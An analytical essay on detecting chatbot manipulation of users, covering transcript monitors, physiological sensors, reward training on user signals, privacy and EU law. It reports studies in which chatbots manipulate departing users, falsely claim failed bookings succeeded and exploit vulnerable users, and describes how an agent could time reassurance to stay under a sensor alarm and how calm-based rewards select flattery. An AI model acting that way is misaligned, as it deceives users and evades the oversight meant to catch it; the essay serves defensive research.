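The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Manipulation can be much more common in a narrow setting. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a study of companion apps by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. The chatbots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of conversations in which users said they were leaving.

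The table uses these rates as stand-ins for the base rate of manipulation. It gives the share of alarms that would be true, with sensitivity fixed at 70%.

| Setting | Base rate | True alarms at 70% specificity | True alarms at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude conversations, severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Relationships and lifestyle, moderate or severe potential | 8% | 17% | 86% |
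| Goodbyes to companion apps | 37% | 58% | 98% |

A stress detector's specificity would probably be worst where the base rate of manipulation is highest, because people discussing a subject like a break-up are often upset before the assistant replies. Monitoring only high-risk subjects may therefore improve the accuracy of alarms less than the higher base rate alone would. Manipulation during goodbyes can be detected more simply, by reading what the chatbot wrote when the user tried to leave.

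For a popular chatbot, even a low rate means many cases. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. A detector with 70% specificity would produce about 30 million false alarms a day on the same conversations.

### What averaging can and can't do

A developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model puts people under more pressure can randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the average signal in each group. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people needed is:

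people per group = 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

Detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group, and detecting a medium one of 0.5 takes about 64. A detector judging one person at a time would be right at most 54% of the time with the small difference and 60% with the medium one.

These sample sizes assume that everyone using the new version experiences the manipulation. If manipulation raises a user's signal by 0.5 standard deviations but happens in only 8% of conversations, the average difference between the groups is only 0.04 standard deviations, and the developer needs 10,000 people in each group. If it happens in one conversation in 1,000, the developer needs 64 million per group. Averaging therefore works best in experiments that put every participant in a situation where the model is likely to manipulate, such as trying to cancel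 a subscription.

If the groups differ, random assignment shows that the new version caused the difference, but the reason could be livelier replies rather than manipulation. If the new version also keeps people talking longer, comparing the last ten minutes of each conversation would compare different kinds of users. A developer that tests ten unrelated signals has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck, so it should choose the main signal in advance.

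Finding no difference wouldn't clear the model either. Threats might raise some users' heart rates while flattery lowers others', leaving the average unchanged.

### Measuring beliefs directly

Researchers can also ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had participants rate their views from 0 to 100, for example on a public policy or on which of two food supplements they preferred, before and after either talking with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or reading a set of cards. The cards favoured one side too, so the comparison showed what the chatbot added to one-sided information. Participants could also act on their views, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

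In the investing experiments, people who talked with the chatbot were more likely than those who read cards to switch sides and to stake their bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, a chatbot with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, Britain and the United States. So a developer can't assume that a model with little effect in one setting will have little effect elsewhere.

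Like users' choices, belief change measures influence of any kind, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy".

A change in ratings would also make a poor alarm for one person. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who talked to a manipulative chatbot without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward its goal, but the standard deviation was 25 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 27% of these people didn't move toward the goal. The chatbot may not have caused all of the average change. The researchers offered people topics they had initially rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. This would affect both groups, so it can't easily explain why people who saw warnings moved only 3.3 points.

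Belief change has a clear advantage over heart rate for comparing groups because it measures something an overseer cares about directly. The main difficulty is knowing which belief to ask about. In an experiment, the researchers choose the chatbot's goal, but a company investigating a real assistant may not know what the assistant is trying to make people believe.

### Asking users whether they noticed

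A company could also ask users whether an assistant seemed biased. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of readers reported bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it also concealed its intent. The published figures imply that about 10% reported bias when the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally.

A report of bias therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for persuasion without concealment, the same as for the hypothetical detector with 70% sensitivity and specificity. With concealment, the ratio is about 1.5. Both ratios might be higher in a comparison with a fully honest chatbot, because the neutral one still put sponsored books first. Asking users takes little effort, but it misses most of the people affected.

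Readers who noticed bias often located it correctly. About 80% of the books they named were sponsored (68% with the concealing chatbot), compared with 20% of the whole catalogue. A reviewer could use such reports to decide which parts of a conversation to check.

Asking people how much they liked a conversation is less useful. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got more thumbs up than average, and so did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because they had already expressed regret.

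People may answer differently once they know how they were steered. When Salvi and colleagues told readers which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about five percentage points in each group that a chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1.2 points in the group that used a search page. Asking users after telling them doesn't require them to notice the steering themselves, but it works only if the company already knows how the assistant steered them.

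### A cartoon dog that reads the conversation

A transcript monitor can also warn users during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points, the researchers had the chatbot use a "dark pattern", a design trick that steers users against their interests. The patterns included flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in unrequested topics and giving harmful advice.

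A separate AI model read each exchange. In two of the five groups, when the model detected a dark pattern, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected pattern and asked a question to make the user think. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups learned about dark patterns beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example. The fifth group got no help.

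| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged a manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect on how often people followed the chatbot. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the one that cost more and had lower ratings. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning.

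Each group had only 30 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so the experiment doesn't show that the other kinds of help are useless. It also doesn't show whether the barking put people off good advice, because every participant used a manipulative chatbot and the figures for following its steering cover only manipulative recommendations.

The monitor agreed with the researchers' script on 92% of replies when they selected it from nine models, but on only about 80% during the experiment. Each participant saw ten replies scripted as manipulative and 18 scripted as harmless. On average, the monitor missed 1.3 of the ten and flagged 4.4 of the 18, which gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 75%. The chatbot didn't always follow the script, but it deviated too rarely to explain the false alarms. When two people checked a sample,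 each found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly harmless replies.

At these rates, an honest conversation of 28 replies would set off about seven false alarms. If ten of 10,000 replies were manipulative, the monitor would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 2,450 others. Text-based monitors have the same base-rate problem, but a reviewer can check a flagged sentence much more easily than a flagged heartbeat.

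### Warnings that come from the chatbot's own plan

The 78% reduction in belief change that Smith and colleagues reported came from DISARM, an interface that displayed the relevant parts of the chatbot's plan for each reply. The chatbot made this plan before writing the reply, including which tactic to use and for what purpose, so DISARM didn't have to detect the manipulation.

The researchers had first tried to identify the tactics and hidden incentives from the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores from 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

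The Watchdog's task was easier because it had to find only five fairly obvious patterns, while DISARM's categories included 17 tactics and five hidden incentives. DISARM's result shows how much an accurate warning could help, but the classifier failed to produce accurate warnings without seeing the chatbot's plan.

### Noticing is different from resisting

In the Watchdog experiment, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative reply. The dismissable warning changed people's choices, but it didn't make them flag significantly more replies or report more manipulation afterwards. The group that received this warning gave the lowest average rating of the five groups for how much manipulation was present, at 3.1 out of 7, though the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

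Noticing manipulation didn't guarantee that people resisted it either. People flagged the chatbot's false claims of human experience more often than any other pattern (14%), yet followed the accompanying suggestion 73% of the time. People who scored better on a test of recognising misinformation flagged slightly more replies but were no less likely to follow the chatbot. The bookshop's "Sponsored" labels also had little effect.

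Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured noticing. Someone busy planning a trip may notice an insincere compliment but not bother to flag it. But what people notice and what they choose can also differ for good reasons, since a reader can know that a book is sponsored and still want it, and a traveller can reject a hotel because of its price without suspecting the chatbot. According to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), earlier research on websites found that aggressive tactics provoked distrust while subtle ones often went unnoticed.

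This makes it harder to say what a bodily signal should detect. A signal that someone has noticed or resisted manipulation would miss many of the people who were influenced, so researchers should test sensors against changes in beliefs and choices as well as against what people say they noticed.

### Would user signals improve a transcript monitor?

The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other screening methods, but found no serious research on doing so. A company could likewise combine a transcript monitor with a stress detector, and their likelihood ratios would multiply if the two made unrelated errors.

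The Watchdog's monitor has a ratio of about 3.6. In the earlier invented example, an alarm from a stress detector with 70% sensitivity and specificity had a ratio of 1.2 for manipulation, and an alarm from a perfect stress detector had a ratio of 2. The last row assumes a better transcript monitor with the same sensitivity and 95% specificity, and no added sensor.

| What raises the alarm | Likelihood ratio | True alarms if 1 in 1,000 cases is manipulative | True alarms if 8% are |
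|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor | 3.6 | 0.4% | 24% |
| Transcript monitor and ordinary stress detector | 4.3 | 0.4% | 27% |
| Transcript monitor and perfect stress detector | 7.1 | 0.7% | 38% |
| Better transcript monitor alone | 17 | 1.7% | 60% |

Requiring both alarms would also miss more manipulation, because most manipulated users in the example don't trigger the ordinary stress detector. Improving the transcript monitor therefore looks more worthwhile than adding a sensor. The monitor in this experiment was Llama 3.3, an open model, and the researchers gave it only definitions of the five patterns, so a better monitor is probably possible.

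User signals could still add information about the *effect* of a message, which its text predicted poorly in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues. They might help reviewers decide which of 1,000 suspicious conversations to read first. But asking users about their beliefs might do this better, so a sensor would have to improve on that too.

None of these experiments with chatbots recorded users' bodily signals, so they can't settle the matter. A suitable test would work as follows:

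1. Researchers randomly assign people wearing sensors to an honest or manipulative chatbot, matched for topic, length and liveliness. Some honest chatbots deliver bad news, and the manipulative ones variously use threats, flattery and omission.
2. Participants state their beliefs before and after the conversation and make a choice with a small real cost. The researchers explain the deception at the end.
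3. A transcript monitor, fixed in advance, scores every conversation. The researchers train one detector on these scores alone, a second on the scores and the sensor data, and a third on the scores and participants' answers to a short question.
4. They test all three detectors on new people and new topics, with thresholds that flag the same share of honest conversations.

The sensors help if the second detector catches more manipulative conversations than the first, but they are worth the trouble only if it also beats the third. The researchers should repeat the test with each person's sensor data swapped for someone else's. If the second detector does just as well with the swapped data, its advantage didn't come from the users' reactions.

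They should also check whether the sensor data predict changes in beliefs and choices better than the transcript does. If the data do this but don't identify the manipulative chatbot, they could help measure harm but not raise an alarm.

The test would need many honest conversations. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 100 of them, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. In the example with ten manipulative conversations among 10,000, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest conversations with no false alarms.

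## What happens if the AI can read the signal or is trained on it?

A manipulator could also use the heart-rate or gaze data that an overseer collects to catch manipulation. The company that runs the assistant might pass it the readings during a conversation, perhaps so it can respond more gently to stress. The company might also use the readings to train its next model.

### Arguing with a headset on

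In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, live access to people's bodily signals. Twenty-four participants each chose four opinions they held on subjects such as education and social media. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, each participant had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with the chatbot, which argued against one of these opinions each time.

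In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, the researchers removed the data and these instructions. The headset was the same in all four conversations.

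Participants first had one conversation of each kind without knowing about the data. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, but it did so in only one of the two remaining conversations.

| Measure | With sensing | Without sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness before disclosure, from 1 to 7 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Opinion moved toward the chatbot, all conversations | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
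| Opinion moved away from the chatbot, all conversations | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Chatbot replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

Hidden sensing raised the persuasiveness rating by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). It was also associated with opinions moving 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's on a seven-point scale, but the 95% interval for this effect runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be tiny. The opinion figures combine conversations before and after disclosure and leave out three in which the participant started neutral.

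After disclosure, the advantage in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no clear change in how far opinions moved. Disclosure always came halfway through, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that of having already had two conversations. Ratings dropped suddenly at the halfway point, though, so gradual fatigue is an unlikely explanation. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

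Participants' ratings of how aroused they felt didn't differ significantly between the two versions. An alarm based on arousal might therefore have had little to detect, though 24 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

### Was it the data or the instruction?

The main experiment switched the data and the instruction on and off together, so it can't show which made the chatbot more persuasive. A preliminary test separated them. Four researchers judged the chatbot's replies to 63 remarks, each from someone who had reported an emotion and had a raised heart rate. The researchers did not know which version of the chatbot had written each reply.

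| What the chatbot received | Judgements that it had adapted to emotion |
|---|---|
| Data and instruction | 99.6% |
| Instruction only | 15.1% |
| Data only | 2.8% |
| Neither | 7.1% |

The test shows that this model rarely adapted visibly unless it had both. It doesn't show that the model inferred emotions correctly, that adapting made its replies more persuasive, or that the data had to be the user's own. The model might have picked a mood and written more confidently if it had been told to infer a mood from any set of numbers. Its replies contained few questions, which fits this explanation, and a chatbot told only to make firm statements might have done as well.

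A better test would keep the instruction but sometimes give the chatbot another person's readings instead of the user's. If the chatbot were equally persuasive with those, the danger would come mainly from the instruction, and removing the sensor would do little to protect users. If it were persuasive only with the user's own readings, those readings would contain useful information about how to persuade her.

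Other reasons for caution are that participants came through university channels, argued about a different topic each time, and re-rated their opinions right after each conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effects of both AI and human persuaders shrank substantially within months. Wei and colleagues also cite large studies in which tailoring messages to people's characteristics added little to a strong general argument.

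GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and it's hard to say which way that biases the result. A current model might make better use of the readings, or it might argue so well without them that they add little.

### Live access can serve the user or the seller

An assistant might read its users' signals for good reasons. *Aura* (2026) describes a language model that changes its response partway through according to the user's facial reactions, which the researchers treat as noisy clues to the user's state. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system intended for people with speech or motor impairments. The researchers recorded the brain activity of ten healthy volunteers looking at AI-generated pictures, and their best program distinguished satisfied from dissatisfied viewers with 81% accuracy. When the system detected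 dissatisfaction with a picture, it revised its instructions and generated a new one.

With one image model, the share of pictures that satisfied users rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92%. That comparison doesn't show how much the brain signal helped, because redrawing every picture several times without using it might also have raised the share. Zhang and colleagues warn that automatic adjustment could replace people's deliberate decisions.

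An AI that can read the user's signals could use them to decide when to push harder. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) warns that AI agents in smart glasses could read the wearer's face, voice, pupils and vital signs, and change tactics in real time. Such an agent could also learn to avoid triggering an alarm based on these signals. If the wearer's pulse rose after a threat, the agent could offer reassurance before the reading crossed the alarm's threshold, then return to the subject later.

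### Why rewarding calm can select flattery

Training could produce the same evasion even if the model has no live access to the signal. A system rewarded for improving a measurement may find ways to do so without improving what the measurement was supposed to represent, an effect often called Goodhart's law.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a subscription and a chatbot can answer in one of three ways. It can honestly list what she would lose, threaten that she'll regret leaving, or flatter her as one of the service's most perceptive members. The scores in this example are invented, and an alarm goes off when her physiological arousal reaches 3.

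| Reply | Influence | Arousal | Influence minus arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Flattery | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If training rewards a chatbot only for influencing the user, the chatbot learns to threaten, which sets off the alarm. If the developer then subtracts the user's arousal from the reward, the chatbot learns to flatter instead. It keeps four-fifths of its influence, and the alarm no longer goes off because flattery needn't cause distress.

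No positive weight on arousal makes the honest reply score highest. If the developer subtracts *w* times arousal, the threat scores 5 − 6*w*, flattery scores 4 and honesty scores 1 − *w*, so flattery beats the threat once *w* exceeds one-sixth. Even a developer who ignored influence and rewarded only low arousal would get flattery, because the honest reply contains slightly unwelcome news, which raises arousal.

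Flattery wins in this example because of the numbers chosen. An honest argument with an influence of 5 and no arousal would beat all three replies. The developer could also give a bonus for honesty, but here it would have to exceed 4 points, whether the developer subtracted arousal in full or ignored it. The lightest useful penalty, with *w* at one-sixth, would reduce the necessary bonus only to about 3.2. The developer would also need a way to judge which replies deserved the bonus, and most of the protection would come from that judgement rather than from the sensor.

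### Machines trained on bodies, eyes and brains

Researchers have used human reactions as rewards for years, mostly to make machines learn faster. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used viewers' facial expressions to help improve a program that draws sketches. In *Visceral Machines* (2018), McDuff and Kapoor recorded the pulse of four people driving through a simulated maze, then trained a network to predict the pulse signal from the view through the windscreen. They rewarded a self-driving program both for doing its task and for avoiding scenes the network associated with stress.

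The program learned faster when its reward gave 25% of the weight to the task and 75% to the predicted pulse. But when the pulse had too much weight, the program avoided collisions by barely moving the car. A chatbot rewarded too heavily for keeping users calm could similarly avoid bad news, disagreement and necessary warnings. Because McDuff and Kapoor's program learned from predicted reactions, a company could train a chatbot this way after recording only a small group of people.

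*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) trained a robot-control program with a reward based partly on the brain response people have when they see a mistake. The program's success rate rose from 22% without the signal to 37% when the signal had a moderate weight in the reward, then fell to 14% at the highest weight. The spread within each condition was larger than these differences, so the pattern is uncertain.

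Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings of brain blood flow from 21 people who watched or steered a simulated robot. Adding the signal to the robot's reward had little or no effect. Adding it to the program's estimates of how good each action was did improve learning. The benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately made the signal noisier, which suggests that the signal itself contributed to the improvement. However, the researchers had trained their decoder to recognise whether the robot's action was close to optimal, which might differ from what the person thought of it.

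Gaze research applies more directly to chatbots. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) gave a reward model information about how readers' eyes would move over each answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, spread this information over neighbouring words, since readers take in more than the word they are looking at. Their best set-up raised accuracy from about 69% to 75%. Another program had predicted the eye movements, so the reward model never used measurements of the people whose preferences it was predicting. Better predictions of preference don't guarantee better answers, because people may prefer to hear that they are right.

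*RLVER* (2025) trains a language model to be empathetic by rewarding it according to a simulated user's emotion score at the end of a conversation. The model could earn as much reward for comforting someone about a bad decision as for helping her avoid it, unless the simulated user is hard to please.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes recording the brain activity of people who rate a model's answers, and possibly their heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. Donoso would also penalise answers that evoke signs of negative emotion, which is close to subtracting arousal in the subscription example. The proposal keeps the ordinary ratings, which might catch some flattery. It is theoretical, and none of the other projects trained a chatbot on users' heart rate or skin conductance, so there is no direct test of whether this would produce flattery.

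### What happens when users' approval is the reward

The evidence about training on approval is better. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. One chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Another learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it.

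In the second case, the researchers also varied how many users would reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The descriptions originally hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained when the researchers removed the hint. An average over all users could easily miss harm concentrated in such a small group.

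A bodily signal might help a model find users who are easier to persuade. In the experiment with messages about teeth, people who were harder to persuade had stronger skin-conductance reactions. If that correlation also holds in ordinary conversations, a model with access to skin conductance might learn to concentrate on people who barely react.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed success. After Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Standard tests for toxicity and excessive agreement often showed little change in the harmful models. Language models played all the users, so real people might have been less forgiving or harder to identify.

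Later work at Meta involved real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would receive a heart emoji. They then trained versions of the assistant with different weights on the predicted hearts and tested each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
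|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Both trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in emotional uses such as role-play and relationship support.

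This shows a real assistant learning to produce a sign of satisfaction while its answers became less helpful, at least according to the helpfulness score. It isn't evidence of manipulation, since a needless goodbye doesn't deceive anyone. The program that predicted hearts also sometimes marked down proper refusals. A reward based on heart rate could also penalise them, because an honest refusal can upset people.

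Hearts worked well for evaluation. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta hadn't trained directly on hearts, the predicted and actual rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95. This shows that the program predicted hearts accurately, but not that more hearts meant better advice.

### Keeping the signal out of the AI's reach

The most direct precaution is to send the readings to a separate program that can alert a reviewer but can't pass anything to the assistant. This stops the assistant from using the readings, but not from persuading people. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 26% of the conversations without sensing. Users also reveal their moods in what they write. And if an alarm interrupts the conversation, the assistant may be able to tell which message caused it. Alerting a reviewer later would avoid that, but it would be too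 late to warn the user.

Companies could also use the signal only for evaluation, but it is hard to keep evaluation separate from training. Filtering the training data to remove conversations that triggered an alarm is a form of training on the alarm, as the booking chatbot's new tactic shows. Choosing which model to release creates a similar pressure. If a developer tests ten versions and releases the one with the lowest arousal score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts to block releases, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

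It would be safer for developers to treat a bad reading as a reason to find out what the model did. If the model had threatened a user, they could then correct the threat itself without rewarding lower arousal. They could also reserve one measurement for a final audit and withhold it from the team that adjusts the model. Even then, a team that made changes after every failed audit would gradually train its models to pass.

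Wei and colleagues recommend logging which signals were available, when the chatbot received them and which instructions were active. An investigator could use such a log to discover that a supposedly supportive assistant had been instructed to use users' stress to sell things. The log wouldn't show what the model inferred from a reading or whether the reading changed its reply. To find that out, the investigator could rerun the conversation several times without the readings, because replies vary. Logging helps only if the company records everything and lets someone independent check the log.

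The researchers also want a visible indicator showing when an assistant is using bodily data, whatever the law requires companies to disclose. Their results give little reason to think an indicator alone would protect people, since disclosure didn't clearly reduce how far opinions moved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

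A mode without sensing gives users more control. Wei and colleagues say it should remove both the data and the instructions to adapt, and users who choose it should keep access to the service. But if the same sensor feeds an oversight alarm, turning it off also removes the alarm. A company could avoid this by letting users block the assistant's access to the sensor but allow the overseer's, though users would have to trust that the two were separate.

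The mode would also let a company measure the effect of sensing by randomly assigning volunteers to use the assistant with sensing on or off. If people bought more of the sponsored products when the assistant could read their pulse, investigators would have a good reason to examine what it told them.

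## What would collecting the signals cost in privacy, and what does the law allow?

A sensor meant to catch manipulation also records the user during every honest conversation. If only one alarm in 429 is true, as in the earlier example, reviewers who check every alarm will read 428 honest conversations, along with data about the users' bodies, for each manipulative one they find.

### What the readings reveal

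Alt and colleagues warn that bodily data can reveal health conditions that users don't know they have, such as an abnormal heart rhythm. The data can also show how tired someone is at different times of day. Employers and insurers might want such information.

Smartwatches can already detect signs of atrial fibrillation, a heart condition. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (2019), Perez and colleagues followed 419,297 Apple Watch wearers, and 0.52% of them received an alert about an irregular pulse. Some of these people then also wore an electrocardiogram patch, which confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time when the watch gave another alert. This is useful to someone who wants a heart check, but a user might not expect a tool that monitors her chatbot for manipulation to reveal a heart condition.

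Heart signals can also indicate a person's age and sex. Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, trained a program on hospital recordings from about half a million patients. The program identified a new patient's sex correctly 90% of the time and was wrong about age by an average of seven years. A watch records much less detail than a hospital machine. Heart signals may also reveal the use of medication such as methadone or beta-blockers.

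Pupils can reveal sexual interest. In *The Eyes Have It*, Rieger and Savin-Williams (2012) showed 325 people sexual videos of men and women. The participants' pupils tended to widen more for the sex they said they were attracted to. This was an average effect under controlled lighting, so pupil data wouldn't reliably reveal one user's orientation. But a wrong guess could endanger someone in a country that punishes homosexuality.

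### Taking the names off

Some signals identify people even when a company stores them without names. Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, used recordings of 55,541 people playing a rhythm game. After training on five minutes of movement per person, their program picked the right player out of the whole group 94% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73% of the time from ten seconds. Everyone was playing the same game with a controller in each hand, so people sitting still and talking to an assistant would probably be harder to tell apart.

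Typing rhythm is a weaker identifier. In *TypeNet* (2021), Acien and colleagues tested whether a program could tell if two samples of typing came from the same person. With a physical keyboard, it wrongly matched samples from different people 2.2% of the time and failed to match samples from the same person equally often. On a touchscreen, both rates were 9.2%. At the physical-keyboard rate, a search for one typist among 10,000 people would return about 220 false matches. Typing rhythm alone wouldn't identify the typist, but it could when combined with her city and the hours she is online.

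These programs need an earlier recording that is linked to a name. A chatbot company usually has one, because its users log in.

### A pulse without a sensor

Users can refuse to wear a watch, but a camera can measure their pulse from a distance. Blood absorbs light, so the colour of the face changes with each heartbeat. The change is too small to see, but software can recover it by averaging over many pixels. Poh, McDuff and Picard (2010) did this with an ordinary webcam in *Non-contact, automated cardiac pulse measurements using video imaging and blind source separation*. For 12 people, the typical error was about 2.3 beats per minute when they sat still and 4.6 when they moved.

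Poor light, heavy video compression and darker skin make it harder to measure a pulse from video. But a user who turns on her camera to show an assistant a broken appliance may also let it measure her pulse. If her flatmate walks into view, it may be able to measure his too, though he hasn't agreed to anything.

### Who would hold the data?

The company whose AI needs checking may also make the sensor, as Google does with Gemini and Fitbit watches. When European regulators approved its purchase of Fitbit in 2020, Google promised to keep European users' Fitbit health data separate from its advertising business for ten years. A similar promise could keep sensor readings separate from a company's AI assistant, though somebody would have to check that the company kept the promise.

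Even an honest company would have a conflict of interest in setting the alarm's threshold, because raising it would reduce both complaints about false alarms and discoveries of manipulation. A dishonest company could covertly use heart rate to persuade people, as in the headset experiment. Alt and colleagues add that attackers who knew a user's state could choose the best moment to attack, so stolen data would be dangerous too.

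The table compares four ways of reducing these risks.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What detection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the user's device | Raw readings never reach the company | Reviewers can't check the reading behind an alarm |
| Independent monitor | The company can't use the readings or hide alarms | Speed, if the monitor has to wait for transcripts |
| Aggregate reporting | Nobody outside the device sees one person's result | Live alarms, and harm to small groups |
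| Paid research panel | Everyone outside the panel | Protection for ordinary users, and rare cases |

Processing the signals on the user's device is the best privacy protection for a live alarm, but the alarm itself still reveals something about the user if the device sends it anywhere. If only the user sees the alarm, the company doesn't learn about it, so nobody corrects the model. An independent monitor could see patterns across thousands of users, but to interpret them it would need people's conversations as well as their pulse data, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

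Aggregate reporting can hide individual results with a method called randomised response. Each device secretly tosses a coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether an alarm went off, and on tails it tosses again and reports "alarm" or "no alarm" at random. A device with an alarm then reports one 75% of the time and a device without an alarm 25% of the time, so a single report proves little about its owner. Across many devices the random answers average out:

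reported share = 0.25 + 0.5 × true share

In the earlier example, a stress detector flagged 46% of manipulated users and 38% of others. With randomised response, those figures become 48% and 44%. The difference is halved, so about 2,400 people per group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting it, instead of 600. A large company could easily reach that number. But if a device reports on the same person every day, the randomness averages out for that person too, and their privacy gradually disappears.

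A paid panel exposes far fewer people, but would rarely encounter serious cases by chance. If 400 panellists each had 20 ordinary conversations, and 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, the panel would encounter about six such conversations. Researchers would therefore have to give panellists tasks in which manipulation was likely.

Privacy also conflicts with accuracy. Alt and colleagues point out that training a detector on data pooled from many people allows anonymisation, but the detector will probably be less accurate than one fitted to each user. Personal baselines require days of recordings from each person.

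### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if these techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerable people. One example in *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, is AI that targets older people with deceptive offers and scams.

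These bans would still allow many of the manipulative conversations an overseer might want to find. For example, steering a reader to a sponsored novel changes her decision but hardly causes significant harm. A pulse reading would also be poor evidence in such a case, because the legal test depends on what the person decided and what harm resulted.

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as has a ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education. Another part of the Future of Privacy Forum's series attributes this last ban to the unequal power between employers and workers and between schools and students. The ban covers recruitment and, in the view of the Dutch data-protection authority, working from home and online learning.

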